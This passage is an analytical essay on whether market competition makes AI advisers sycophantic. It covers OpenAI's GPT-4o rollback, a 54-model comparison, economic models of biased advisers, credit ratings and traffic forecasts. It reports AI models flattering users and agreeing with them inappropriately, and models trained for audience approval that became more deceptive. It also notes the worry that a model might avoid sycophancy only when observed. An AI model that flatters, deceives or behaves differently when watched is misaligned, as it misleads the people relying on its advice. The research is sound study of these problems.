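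Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, writes that she enjoyed hearing ChatGPT call her ideas for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer" until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up button could easily have recorded her pleasure and missed her later doubt. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

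The rollback shows that approval in an A/B test doesn't guarantee a product's success. It is weaker evidence that customers will reject agreeable advice. The complaints came within days, too soon for many subscriptions to lapse. They also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been the people returning more often. These users could also compare the responses they got. A user who is told privately that her idea is brilliant may believe it until she sees ChatGPT telling everyone else the same thing.

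A 7 per cent forecast from Alder, by contrast, would not have looked ridiculous in a screenshot. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when people would notice.

The rollback didn't remove all of the sycophancy either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as "GG", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company chose GG because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

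Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, thinks the update was a simple training and evaluation error. OpenAI had many measures showing that the model had improved but none of what was wrong with it, so its staff trusted the numbers. He reports that people who train models' behaviour at leading companies aren't thinking about user retention at all. Even if that is true of the engineers, HH's daily return rate counted in its favour.

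Lambert's reading implies that OpenAI could avoid a repeat by testing for sycophancy, and the company promised to run such tests. It also said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Testing can reveal when candour reduces return visits, but the company must still be willing to accept fewer visits.

### The pressure to restore warmth

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The company had strong reasons besides embarrassment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

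Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. Yet Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview published as *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that overall use of ChatGPT had gone up since GPT-5's release. The people who protested were evidently a small part of the market.

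In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Users can now choose among personalities that include "friendly" and "candid".

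In December, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that his memo called for "better use of user signals", including the one-click feedback that had contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. They write that training on such signals had significantly increased daily users, as measured on OpenAI's internal dashboards, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with its worst effects.

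The OpenAI memos are the clearest evidence that competition, and not only customers' taste, can push a company to seek user approval, but they don't show that OpenAI went on to make its advice less accurate. A company can also use user signals to find answers that are slow, confusing or wrong, and fixing those would bring people back too.

Restoring a model's warmth need not mean restoring its tendency to agree with users. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could adjust warmth and enthusiasm. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January 2026. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a company may find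 it hard to make a model warmer without also making it more agreeable.

#### GPT-4o's withdrawal and the protests since

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people and reported that many were furious. They disliked GPT-5.2 partly because its safeguards discouraged the sort of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. The 0.1 per cent figure understates how many people would have liked GPT-4o, since users had to select it in place of the default. Even so, the withdrawal shows that OpenAI was not trying to keep every loyal customer.

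The protests have continued. In October 2026, users filled Altman's online question session with requests to bring back GPT-4o, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so people could run it themselves. OpenAI still sells access to GPT-4o to software developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says this access will end in January 2027.

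People get used to a model's manner and dislike losing it whether or not it flattered them, so not all of this loyalty is demand for agreement. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.6, a much later model, its fans also called the change painful and the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

OpenAI has also removed some features that look designed to prolong conversations. TechRadar reported that earlier in 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what the company called teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…". Like the soggy cereal café, such phrases are easy for users to spot and mock.

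### A comparison of 54 models

OpenAI's experience may be unique to that company. To see how other models behave, Conlon and Schwardmann took the 30 decisions from their experiment and wrote two opening messages for each, one for each way a user might lean. They sent the 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each model's first reply.

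Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the version that Conlon and Schwardmann had deliberately made more sycophantic. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 there has been no significant trend. The estimated slope was slightly upward, but if there were no real trend, random variation would still produce a slope at least that far from zero about one time in seven. Even if the increase were real, at that rate models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the altered version.

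Sycophancy levelled off between 2024 and 2026, when companies were competing hard for users. If competition were driving them to make their AI ever more agreeable, it should have risen. The levelling-off fits the earlier suggestion that people like agreement only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that companies may already have settled near the level users prefer. Efforts to reduce sycophancy might also have cancelled out an upward pressure.

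All 54 models were sycophantic, but this doesn't show that markets made them so. The companies train their models with similar methods on similar text, and a monopolist that did the same could have got the same result. A polite human adviser might also start with the reasons in favour of a plan.

The comparison also tested only first replies to strangers, while many commercial assistants remember their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before a question that invited sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

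The profiles and questions were artificial, so everyday effects may be smaller. But the mayor's assistant would probably know that she had campaigned on the pension promise. A company could add memory because customers find it convenient, and make its adviser more agreeable as a side effect. A comparison of first replies to users the AI knows nothing about would miss this change.

### What subscriptions, advertising and business contracts reward

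How much a company gains from a return visit depends on who pays for the AI. If the mayor pays a flat monthly fee for Alder, her tenth conversation of the day brings in no extra revenue, and Alder's maker has to pay for the computing power. If advertisers pay, each conversation is another chance to show her an ad. If the city pays under a contract, its finance department may want evidence that the answers are right, regardless of what the mayor likes to hear.

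| Source of income | What brings in more money | When agreement pays | When candour pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Sign-ups and renewals | Users renew because they feel supported | Users discover bad advice before they renew |
| Advertising | Frequent visits and long conversations | Users come back for reassurance | Users leave a source they no longer trust |
| Business contracts | Useful work, renewals and wider use | The person receiving the advice also chooses the supplier | The buyer can check the work |

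Advertising gives the strongest reason to maximise use, and OpenAI introduced advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans in February 2026, as AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports. Two months earlier, Altman's code red had delayed work on advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI was therefore concerned about daily users before it ran advertisements, when subscriptions alone were enough to make return visits matter.

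More of the money in AI now comes from businesses. Sacra, which collects data for investors, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $40 billion in July 2026 and says more than half of OpenAI's revenue comes from business customers. Anthropic, whose Claude Code is a leading tool for programmers, had passed $65 billion a year in revenue by August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Google and Meta still earn most of their income from advertising, although both can use AI to improve products they already sell.

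Business customers should generally make agreement less profitable. A programmer finds out quickly whether code works, and a company gains nothing from an assistant that praises a faulty program. But the pension forecast is also a business purchase, and nobody in the mayor's office can test it the way a programmer tests code. How profitable agreement is depends on whether the buyer can check the answer and whether the buyer is the person who wants agreement.

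Different kinds of customer also affect one another because, as Lambert points out, companies train a single default model for many uses and users. Programmers' demand for accuracy could make the mayor's adviser more candid, while thumbs-up clicks from people seeking comfort could make it less so. The 54-model comparison included companies that depend mainly on advertising and others that depend mainly on business customers, and all their models favoured the user's side. A company's source of income may therefore affect how sycophantic its models are, but it can't be the whole explanation.

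## Whether competition between advisers rewards agreement or accuracy

If Alder flatters the mayor, Birch's maker can respond by having Birch tell her what Alder left out or flatter her more. Competition could therefore make AI advice more accurate or more agreeable. The argument's third premise is that it makes advice more agreeable. OpenAI's memos show how one company reacted to competition, but not whether a whole market will end up favoring accurate or agreeable advice.

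### When customers enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but dislike heavy slant. A newspaper receives some evidence and can slant its report by leaving facts out. A reader's satisfaction is

(value of reading the news) − *h* × (slant)² − *k* × (distance between the report and the reader's belief)² − price,

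where *h* measures the reader's dislike of slant and *k* the reader's liking for confirmation. The report that satisfies this reader most is a weighted average of belief and evidence:

(*k* × belief + *h* × evidence) / (*k* + *h*).

The same formula can describe a pension forecast. The mayor believes that the fund will earn 7 per cent, and the evidence supports 4. If she likes confirmation as much as she dislikes slant, the forecast that satisfies her most is 5.5 per cent.

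If every official in the country expected 7 per cent, a single AI company would sell them all a forecast of 5.5. A second company would offer the same forecast, and competition would only lower the price. The slant here is the same with one company or two, so competition neither causes nor removes it. Customers who care only about accuracy get an unslanted report in either case.

Competition does more harm when customers disagree. Suppose officials' beliefs are spread evenly between 1 and 7 per cent. A single company serving them all aims at the middle and reports 4. Two companies make their forecasts differ, because the more they differ, the less each company has to cut its price to keep its customers. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's solution, each company slants towards a point 1.5 times as far from the centre as its most extreme customer. With the numbers above, one company forecasts 1.75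 per cent and the other 6.25, although even the most optimistic official would prefer 5.5.

In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News*, Mullainathan compared the newspapers to ice-cream sellers on a beach. A single seller sets up in the middle, where most swimmers can reach the stand. A second seller who also set up there could compete only on price, so the two go to opposite ends. A monopolist who owned two newspapers would also make them different, but would have no reason to make either more extreme than its readers. Competition therefore causes the extra slant, as the third premise requires.

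AI advisers, however, can tailor their answers. If Alder can tell what each official believes, its maker doesn't need to choose one slant for everyone. Each official is then a separate market with a single belief, and the mayor gets 5.5 from either company at a low price. On this model, competition between personalised advisers would produce the same slant as a monopoly.

### Asking more than one adviser

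If one newspaper slants its coverage by leaving out discouraging facts and another by leaving out encouraging ones, someone who reads both gets all the facts, provided that neither newspaper invents any. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences between readers matter more for accuracy than competition does, because they give newspapers a reason to slant in opposite directions.

In the model, when two newspapers slant in the same direction, a person who reads both learns only what the less slanted one reports. This seems closer to the position of AI users, because all 54 AI models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared favoured the user's side, though about two-thirds did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. If the mayor consulted several, she might do about as well as if she had consulted only the most candid one. She would probably learn more by asking one model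 twice, the second time posing as her opponent.

Using several sources can also change what those sources report. Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, studies readers who want only accuracy and sources that, to look competent, confirm what readers expect. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that independent rivals make such sources more honest, but in their main model of competition, readers may see a second report even if they don't seek it out. In Panova's model, readers choose whether to use one source or two.

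If two sources give the same report, readers usually consider them equally competent and keep using both. If the sources disagree and the truth hasn't come out, readers keep the one that said what they expected and drop the other. A source with unwelcome findings therefore risks losing all its readers to a rival that gives the expected answer, which a monopolist doesn't. But if both sources report the unwelcome finding, each makes the other more believable, and readers may keep both.

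Which effect is stronger depends on how sure readers were to begin with. The table applies Panova's formulas to a case where a less competent source is right 75 per cent of the time. It shows how likely readers must be, at minimum, to learn the truth later if sources are to stay honest.

| Readers' confidence in the expected answer | With one source | With two competing sources |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | No feedback needed | 45% |
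| 85% | 90% | 71% |

Readers who are 80 per cent sure of their view would keep a lone source even after bad news, so the source has no reason to hide it. Adding a competitor gives the source a reason to do so. Readers who are 85 per cent sure would drop a lone source that contradicted them, so a second source helps because it might confirm the bad news. These figures indicate when honest reporting can last, but the model always has another outcome in which the sources' first reports tell readers nothing.

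Panova expects competition to improve news on subjects such as the weather, where people share fairly precise expectations, and to worsen it on controversial subjects such as climate policy, where the quality of the reporting remains uncertain. A thirty-year pension forecast is more like the controversial subjects. The model also assumes that a second report costs almost nothing. That is true of free chatbots, but the mayor's office can afford only one contract, so it can't keep both advisers even when they agree.

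Many people use only one source even when a second is cheap. Panova cites a study of Italian daily newspapers, covering 1992 to 2006, in which between 25 and 62 per cent of each paper's readers read no other daily. Counting people with accounts at two AI companies would overstate how much people compare answers, because someone who uses one assistant for programming and another for personal advice still gets only one opinion on each question. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied did compare several AIs' answers, but they already suspected flattery.

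### How opposite biases can cancel

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic argument about competition between AI advisers. They show that a user can do nearly as well with several biased advisers as with one that fully shares her goals, if the advisers' biases differ in the right way.

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*. Let *U*₁ to *U*ₙ be the values that the *n* companies place on the same outcomes. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

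|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every state. In words, some weighted average of the companies' interests comes within a small error *ε* of the user's. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*, so the user's interests must lie in or near the convex hull of the companies' interests. No single company has to be close to her.

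Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI's goals are to help patients recover and to sell its sponsor's drugs. Because each company gains sales only by taking them from another, the commercial interests cancel out when the AIs' goals are averaged, leaving only the patients' interest.

An example shows why this can force advisers to be honest. Suppose, for this example only, that the makers of Alder and Birch both have a stake in the mayor's decision. Alder's maker also sells software for running generous pensions, so it gains 5 points if the city keeps the promise. Birch's maker sells private savings plans that workers would buy if the city trimmed their pensions, so it loses 5 points if the city keeps the promise. Otherwise, both share the mayor's goals for the city.

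| State of the fund | City's decision | Value to the mayor | Value to Alder's maker | Value to Birch's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Keep the promise | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| Strong | Trim it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak | Keep the promise | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| Weak | Trim it | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Alder's maker always wants her to keep the promise, and Birch's maker always wants her to trim it. Yet the two makers' values average to hers in every row.

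The mayor thinks the fund is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without advice, she would trim the promise, which is worth 5.5 to her on average. If she knew the truth, she would keep the promise when the fund was strong and trim it when the fund was weak, which is worth 7.

If neither AI tells her anything useful, she trims, and Alder's maker gets 5.5. It would get 9.5 if Alder told her the truth, because she would then keep the promise half the time, so it has a reason to make Alder honest. Once she relies on Alder, its maker is tempted to have Alder recommend keeping the promise whenever the fund is strong and also three times in four when the fund is weak. She would still have just enough reason to follow the advice. But Birch's maker would then get only about 1.1, and it could raise this to 4.5 by making Birch tell her the truth to win her over.

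The general proof follows the same reasoning. Because the companies' values average to the user's, her gain from a switch to honest advice equals the average of their gains. So if an outcome leaves her worse off than honest advice would, at least one company would gain by making its AI honest, and the outcome can't last.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, each for an equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its AI while the others keep theirs the same.

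1. The user talks to all the AIs and makes the best use of what she learns. If an adviser that fully shared her goals could lead her to the best decision, her expected result in every equilibrium is within 2*ε* of what that adviser would achieve.
2. The user is less calculating. She tells each AI honestly how good she thinks each option is, and then usually, though not always, picks the one that looks best. She still does nearly as well as possible if her information and the AIs' partly duplicate each other, although the guarantee has more sources of error.
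3. The user evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one. She again does within 2*ε* as well as with an adviser that fully shared her goals, without any further assumption about who knows what.

They also tested whether averages of biased AIs come close to people's values. They gave an AI a prompt describing how to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then produced 100 rewordings of the prompt to stand in for imperfect copies. A weighted combination of the copies matched the original judgements substantially better than any one copy. They found the same with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. But in the ethics and film tests the AIs differed only because their prompts were worded differently, and such errors are more likely to point in different directions than errors that every company has a commercial reason to make.

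### A bias that every adviser shares

If all the companies benefit from pleasing the user, no weighting of their interests will remove that benefit. Suppose Birch's maker stops selling savings plans and both companies gain 5 points when the city keeps the promise, because a pleased mayor is more likely to buy other products from the AI industry. Every average of their interests then includes the same 5 points. The smallest possible *ε* is 2.5, so the theorem guarantees the mayor only 7 − 5 = 2, less than the 5.5 she can get without any advice.

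Competition doesn't help the mayor in this case. If both AIs recommend keeping the promise whenever the fund is strong and three times in four when it is weak, each company gets about 9.9. If either company's AI switched to telling the truth, that company would get 9.5, so neither has a reason to switch. The mayor is no better off than if she had asked nobody.

Biases from political leanings and drug sponsorships might well cancel out because they differ between companies, but the bias toward pleasing customers probably won't, because every company that sells advice has it.

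Even the existing differences between advisers could shrink. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) analyses platforms that each choose which AI model to offer. In one example, two platforms offer different models that suit different users. When a third model that performs well for nearly everyone becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and users' average welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The loss is tiny, but two platforms running the same model would also share its biases, so the mayor would learn little by consulting both.

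#### What the customer measures

The companies in Collina and colleagues' model care about what the user does, whichever adviser she uses. Real companies also want her to choose them, which could be good for her. For example, if a mayor could tell how valuable each adviser's forecasts were, companies that wanted her contract would compete to be the most accurate.

The third result assumes that she can. In it, the user works out the expected value of relying on an AI across all the decisions she might face before choosing one. A company can approximate this for programming assistants by testing each one on a few hundred tasks. The mayor can't do it for thirty-year forecasts, so she will probably judge the advisers by something easier to observe, such as how well they explain themselves or whether they seem to understand her city. Companies will then compete on that measure. Cheng and colleagues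 found that people rated agreeable answers as higher in quality, so if customers go by such ratings, competition would favour Alder.

The optimistic theorem and the pessimistic argument therefore rely on much the same mechanism, in which companies supply what customers select for. They differ in whether customers select for good decisions, as in the theorem, or at least partly for agreement, as in the argument.

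Personalisation through memory and user profiles could improve advice for people who judge it by results and worsen it for people who judge it by how much they like it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users with different goals. If companies can tailor their AI to each user, then under a similar condition every user does nearly as well as she would with an adviser that shared her goals and knew everything the companies collectively know. If each company must offer everyone the same AI, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which the AIs tell users almost nothing, because a company may withhold useful information from everyone to stop some users acting on it in ways it dislikes. But for customers who enjoy confirmation, tailoring lets a company match its advice to each person's beliefs.

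### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to AI models trained to win an audience's approval. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a text. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on each version and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked new texts from the trained and untrained models for claims that the source material didn't support and for other harmful content.

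The abstract reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure means that the trained Llama model won 56.3 per cent of its contests against the untrained one, 6.3 percentage points more than half. The deception figure is a relative increase. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of the total, or about three more in every thousand.

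The table compares results from the second training method only.

| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with the falsehood before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
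| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In most cases, the models became more persuasive and less truthful, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model said a watch case was made of soft silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. The models' campaign statements also became more populist, and their social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often.

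However, winning and lying are not consistently linked. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra sales, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. So audiences don't always reward falsehood, and some of the falsehoods may have been side effects of training that didn't help to persuade anyone.

The audience was simulated, although El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants who compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated rate. But neither the simulated buyers nor the real participants received the product, so nobody could discover that the case wasn't silicone and return it.

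The models were also selling and campaigning, not advising a client. People expect sales pitches and campaigns to be one-sided, but the mayor hires an adviser to tell her what is true. El and Zou present the experiment as a study of competition, but each model learned from contests between two of its own texts, so a monopolist that tested different versions on its users could get the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the second premise, that companies can detect and supply what audiences like, than for the claim that rivalry makes the problem worse.

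### What happened to credit ratings when a third agency grew

Credit rating is one of the few older markets where researchers have seen competition between advisers increase and could later check the advice. An agency grades how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Investors want an accurate rating, but the company wants a high one so that it can borrow more cheaply. A mayor who buys a forecast to show to her council is in a similar position to the company.

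For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating market. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to compare how the two older agencies behaved where they faced more and less competition.

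Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched the market's pricing of risk less closely and predicted default less accurately. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

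Companies' accounts predicted default at least as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that default wasn't inherently harder to predict there. Greater difficulty also wouldn't explain why ratings went up. Fitch's share didn't rise with profits or with demand for borrowing. Becker and Milbourn also repeated the analysis using the growth predicted by Fitch's 1995 market share, which later events couldn't have influenced. Fitch's share wasn't randomly assigned across industries, however, so an unmeasured change in particular industries could still explain the results.

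Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An agency that refuses to inflate a rating may lose a fee now in return for more business later. If a new rival will take much of that later business, the agency gains less by refusing. Other economists argue that competition strengthens the reason to protect a reputation, because a bad one does little harm to a company whose customers have nowhere else to go. Both could be true, and Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition.

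#### Shopping for a favourable answer

Competition can also bias the advice that people see, even when every adviser tries to be accurate. If a client can ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the highest, the published ratings will be too high on average.

The same thing could happen if the mayor asked several candid AIs about the pension fund and showed the council only the highest forecast. Suppose their forecasts average 4 per cent, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of two forecasts would average about 4.6 per cent, the highest of three about 4.8, and the highest of five about 5.2. The forecast the council sees becomes more inflated as the mayor asks more AIs, and training each AI to be less sycophantic would not help.

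Becker and Milbourn describe two models of this behaviour, both about complex financial products such as bundles of mortgages. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, clients shop around more and disclose more biased ratings as the products become more complex. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value. Competition makes the problem worse in both models.

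Ratings shopping doesn't explain what happened after Fitch expanded. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a rating it dislikes. Issuers of complex products can suppress one by withholding the information an agency would need. AI advice is more like the complex products, because no adviser will publish a forecast for the mayor's pension fund without being asked, and the council won't know how many forecasts she rejected.

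#### Markets where competition helped

Competition between advisers has had better results elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one rater. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that competition between agencies that rate government debt weakens any tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts.

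Becker and Milbourn point out that share analysts differ from corporate bond rating agencies in two ways. Analysts' income comes indirectly from the investors who use their advice, not from the companies they judge. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon find out who was right, while an agency may first rate a bond ten or even twenty years before the company has to repay it.

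## Why advice about the long term is harder to discipline

Customers can drop a bad adviser only once they know the advice was bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants talked repeatedly with AI advisers. They learned which advisers to rely on only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in live conversations with people who were already confident of the true answer. The mayor won't learn the right answer about her pension fund for thirty years, and she is already confident of an answer that the evidence doesn't support.

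### How a long wait weakens a reputation

A reputation for accuracy protects candour when being right brings in business. If Birch warned the mayor about next year's budget and proved right, the mayor would remember it when the contract came up for renewal. But she will probably have replaced Birch long before anyone can judge a thirty-year forecast. By then, she and the officials who recommended Alder will have left office. A successor who discovers the shortfall could refuse to deal with Alder's maker, but only if the company still exists and someone remembers what Alder forecast.

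Even after thirty years, it may not be clear who was right. Suppose the fund's yearly returns vary randomly around their true average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, roughly what might be expected of a fund invested heavily in shares. A councillor starts with even odds on whether the true average is 4 per cent or 7, and the fund then earns exactly 4 per cent a year on average. By Bayes' rule, she should be 53 per cent sure of Birch's figure of 4 per cent after three years, 61 per cent after ten and 79 per cent after thirty. If Alder's maker then blamed bad luck, there would still be about a one in five chance that it was right.

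A city can also run out of money because its population shrinks, its workers live longer than expected or a later mayor makes new promises, so Alder's maker can blame one of these instead.

A successful warning also removes some of the evidence for it. Suppose the mayor believes Birch and trims the promise. If the city is solvent in thirty years, her opponents can say it was never in danger and that she cut workers' pensions for nothing. Birch's maker can partly guard against this by having Birch forecast things the mayor can't change. Her decision won't affect market returns, so anyone can compare the 4 per cent forecast with the actual figure. But nobody can check in the same way whether the original promise would have bankrupted the city.

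### When candour pays

Delay erodes the reward for candour because a candid adviser may lose the client before the truth emerges. Suppose, using invented figures, that a candid adviser has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a client each year and an agreeable one has a 90 per cent chance. If the truth takes twenty years to emerge, the candid adviser has about a 1 per cent chance of still having the client, compared with about 12 per cent for the agreeable one. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a reward twenty years away is also worth only about 15 per cent of its face value today.

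To compare the two strategies, suppose that each adviser collects one fee at every yearly renewal until the truth emerges in year *T*. The agreeable adviser then loses the client. The candid adviser, if the client is still there, receives a bonus *B*, such as a larger contract. The fees of an adviser with retention rate *r* are worth

*r*/1.1 + (*r*/1.1)² + … + (*r*/1.1)^*T*

today, and the bonus adds *B* × (0.8/1.1)^*T* for the candid adviser. The last column of the table shows how large the bonus must be for candour to earn as much as agreement.

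| Truth emerges after | Candid adviser still has the client | Agreeable adviser still has the client | Value today of a reward of 100 | Bonus needed, in yearly fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 90% | 91 | 0.13 |
| 5 years | 33% | 59% | 62 | 3.6 |
| 10 years | 11% | 35% | 39 | 32 |
| 20 years | 1% | 12% | 15 | about 1,000 |

If the truth emerges after a year, a bonus of an eighth of a fee is enough to make candor worthwhile for the adviser, but if it takes twenty years, no client would pay the bonus needed. If the truth vindicated the candid adviser only half the time, the bonus would have to be at least twice as large.

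The twenty-year figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

- If the company doesn't discount the future at all, the bonus falls from about 1,000 fees to about 340.
- If the candid adviser keeps 89 per cent of clients a year instead of 80, it falls to about 17.
- If the candid adviser gets the reward even when this client has left, because other customers hear that the forecast was right, it falls to about 12.

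Patience does little to help the candid adviser, mainly because the client leaves before the forecast comes true. If candid and agreeable advisers kept clients equally well, any bonus for being right would be enough to favour candour, however late it came. Candour can still be profitable over long periods if clients barely mind it, or if being right about one client wins business from others.

The evidence on how much customers mind is mixed. Naveed and Fain found that people trusted the accuracy-first version of their chatbot about half a point less on a five-point scale than the default version, which could well make them quicker to leave. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no extra demand for a chatbot more agreeable than usual. An AI company might lose almost no customers if its adviser were slightly more candid than its rivals', but a lot of them if it contradicted customers whenever the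 evidence required it.

### Traffic forecasts for railways and roads

Planners have long produced forecasts for clients who badly want a particular answer. Before a government decides to build a railway or a motorway, they estimate how many people will use it. The project's promoters would like the number to be high, and the true figure isn't known until years later.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecasts with actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries, all completed between 1969 and 1998. Where they could, they used the forecast that decision-makers had when they chose to build and the traffic from the first year of operation.

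| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Average traffic compared with the forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% below the forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% above the forecast | None | 28% |

Rail forecasts were on average about double the real number of passengers, an overestimate of 106 per cent. Including two German projects with unusually high traffic lowers the average overestimate to 65 per cent. In Bangkok, forecasts for the $2 billion Skytrain were 2.5 times the actual traffic, and the city ended up with platforms too long for its trains and a garage full of carriages it didn't need.

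Rail forecasts were as inflated at the end of the thirty years as at the beginning, although many earlier ones had visibly failed by then. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that promoters had learned that inflated forecasts get projects built and carry little penalty. They mention an American government study, then unfinished, in which 68 per cent of 19 newer rail projects fell more than 20 per cent short of their forecasts. That would be an improvement on 84 per cent, though they doubt it is statistically significant.

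The same data count against a simple claim that longer delays produce more bias, because the errors were no larger for projects that took longer to go from decision to opening. However, all of these projects took years, so even the shortest delays may have been too long for reputation to discipline forecasters. Road forecasts, which also took years to check, erred in both directions, so delay evidently makes forecasts optimistic only when somebody also gains from optimism.

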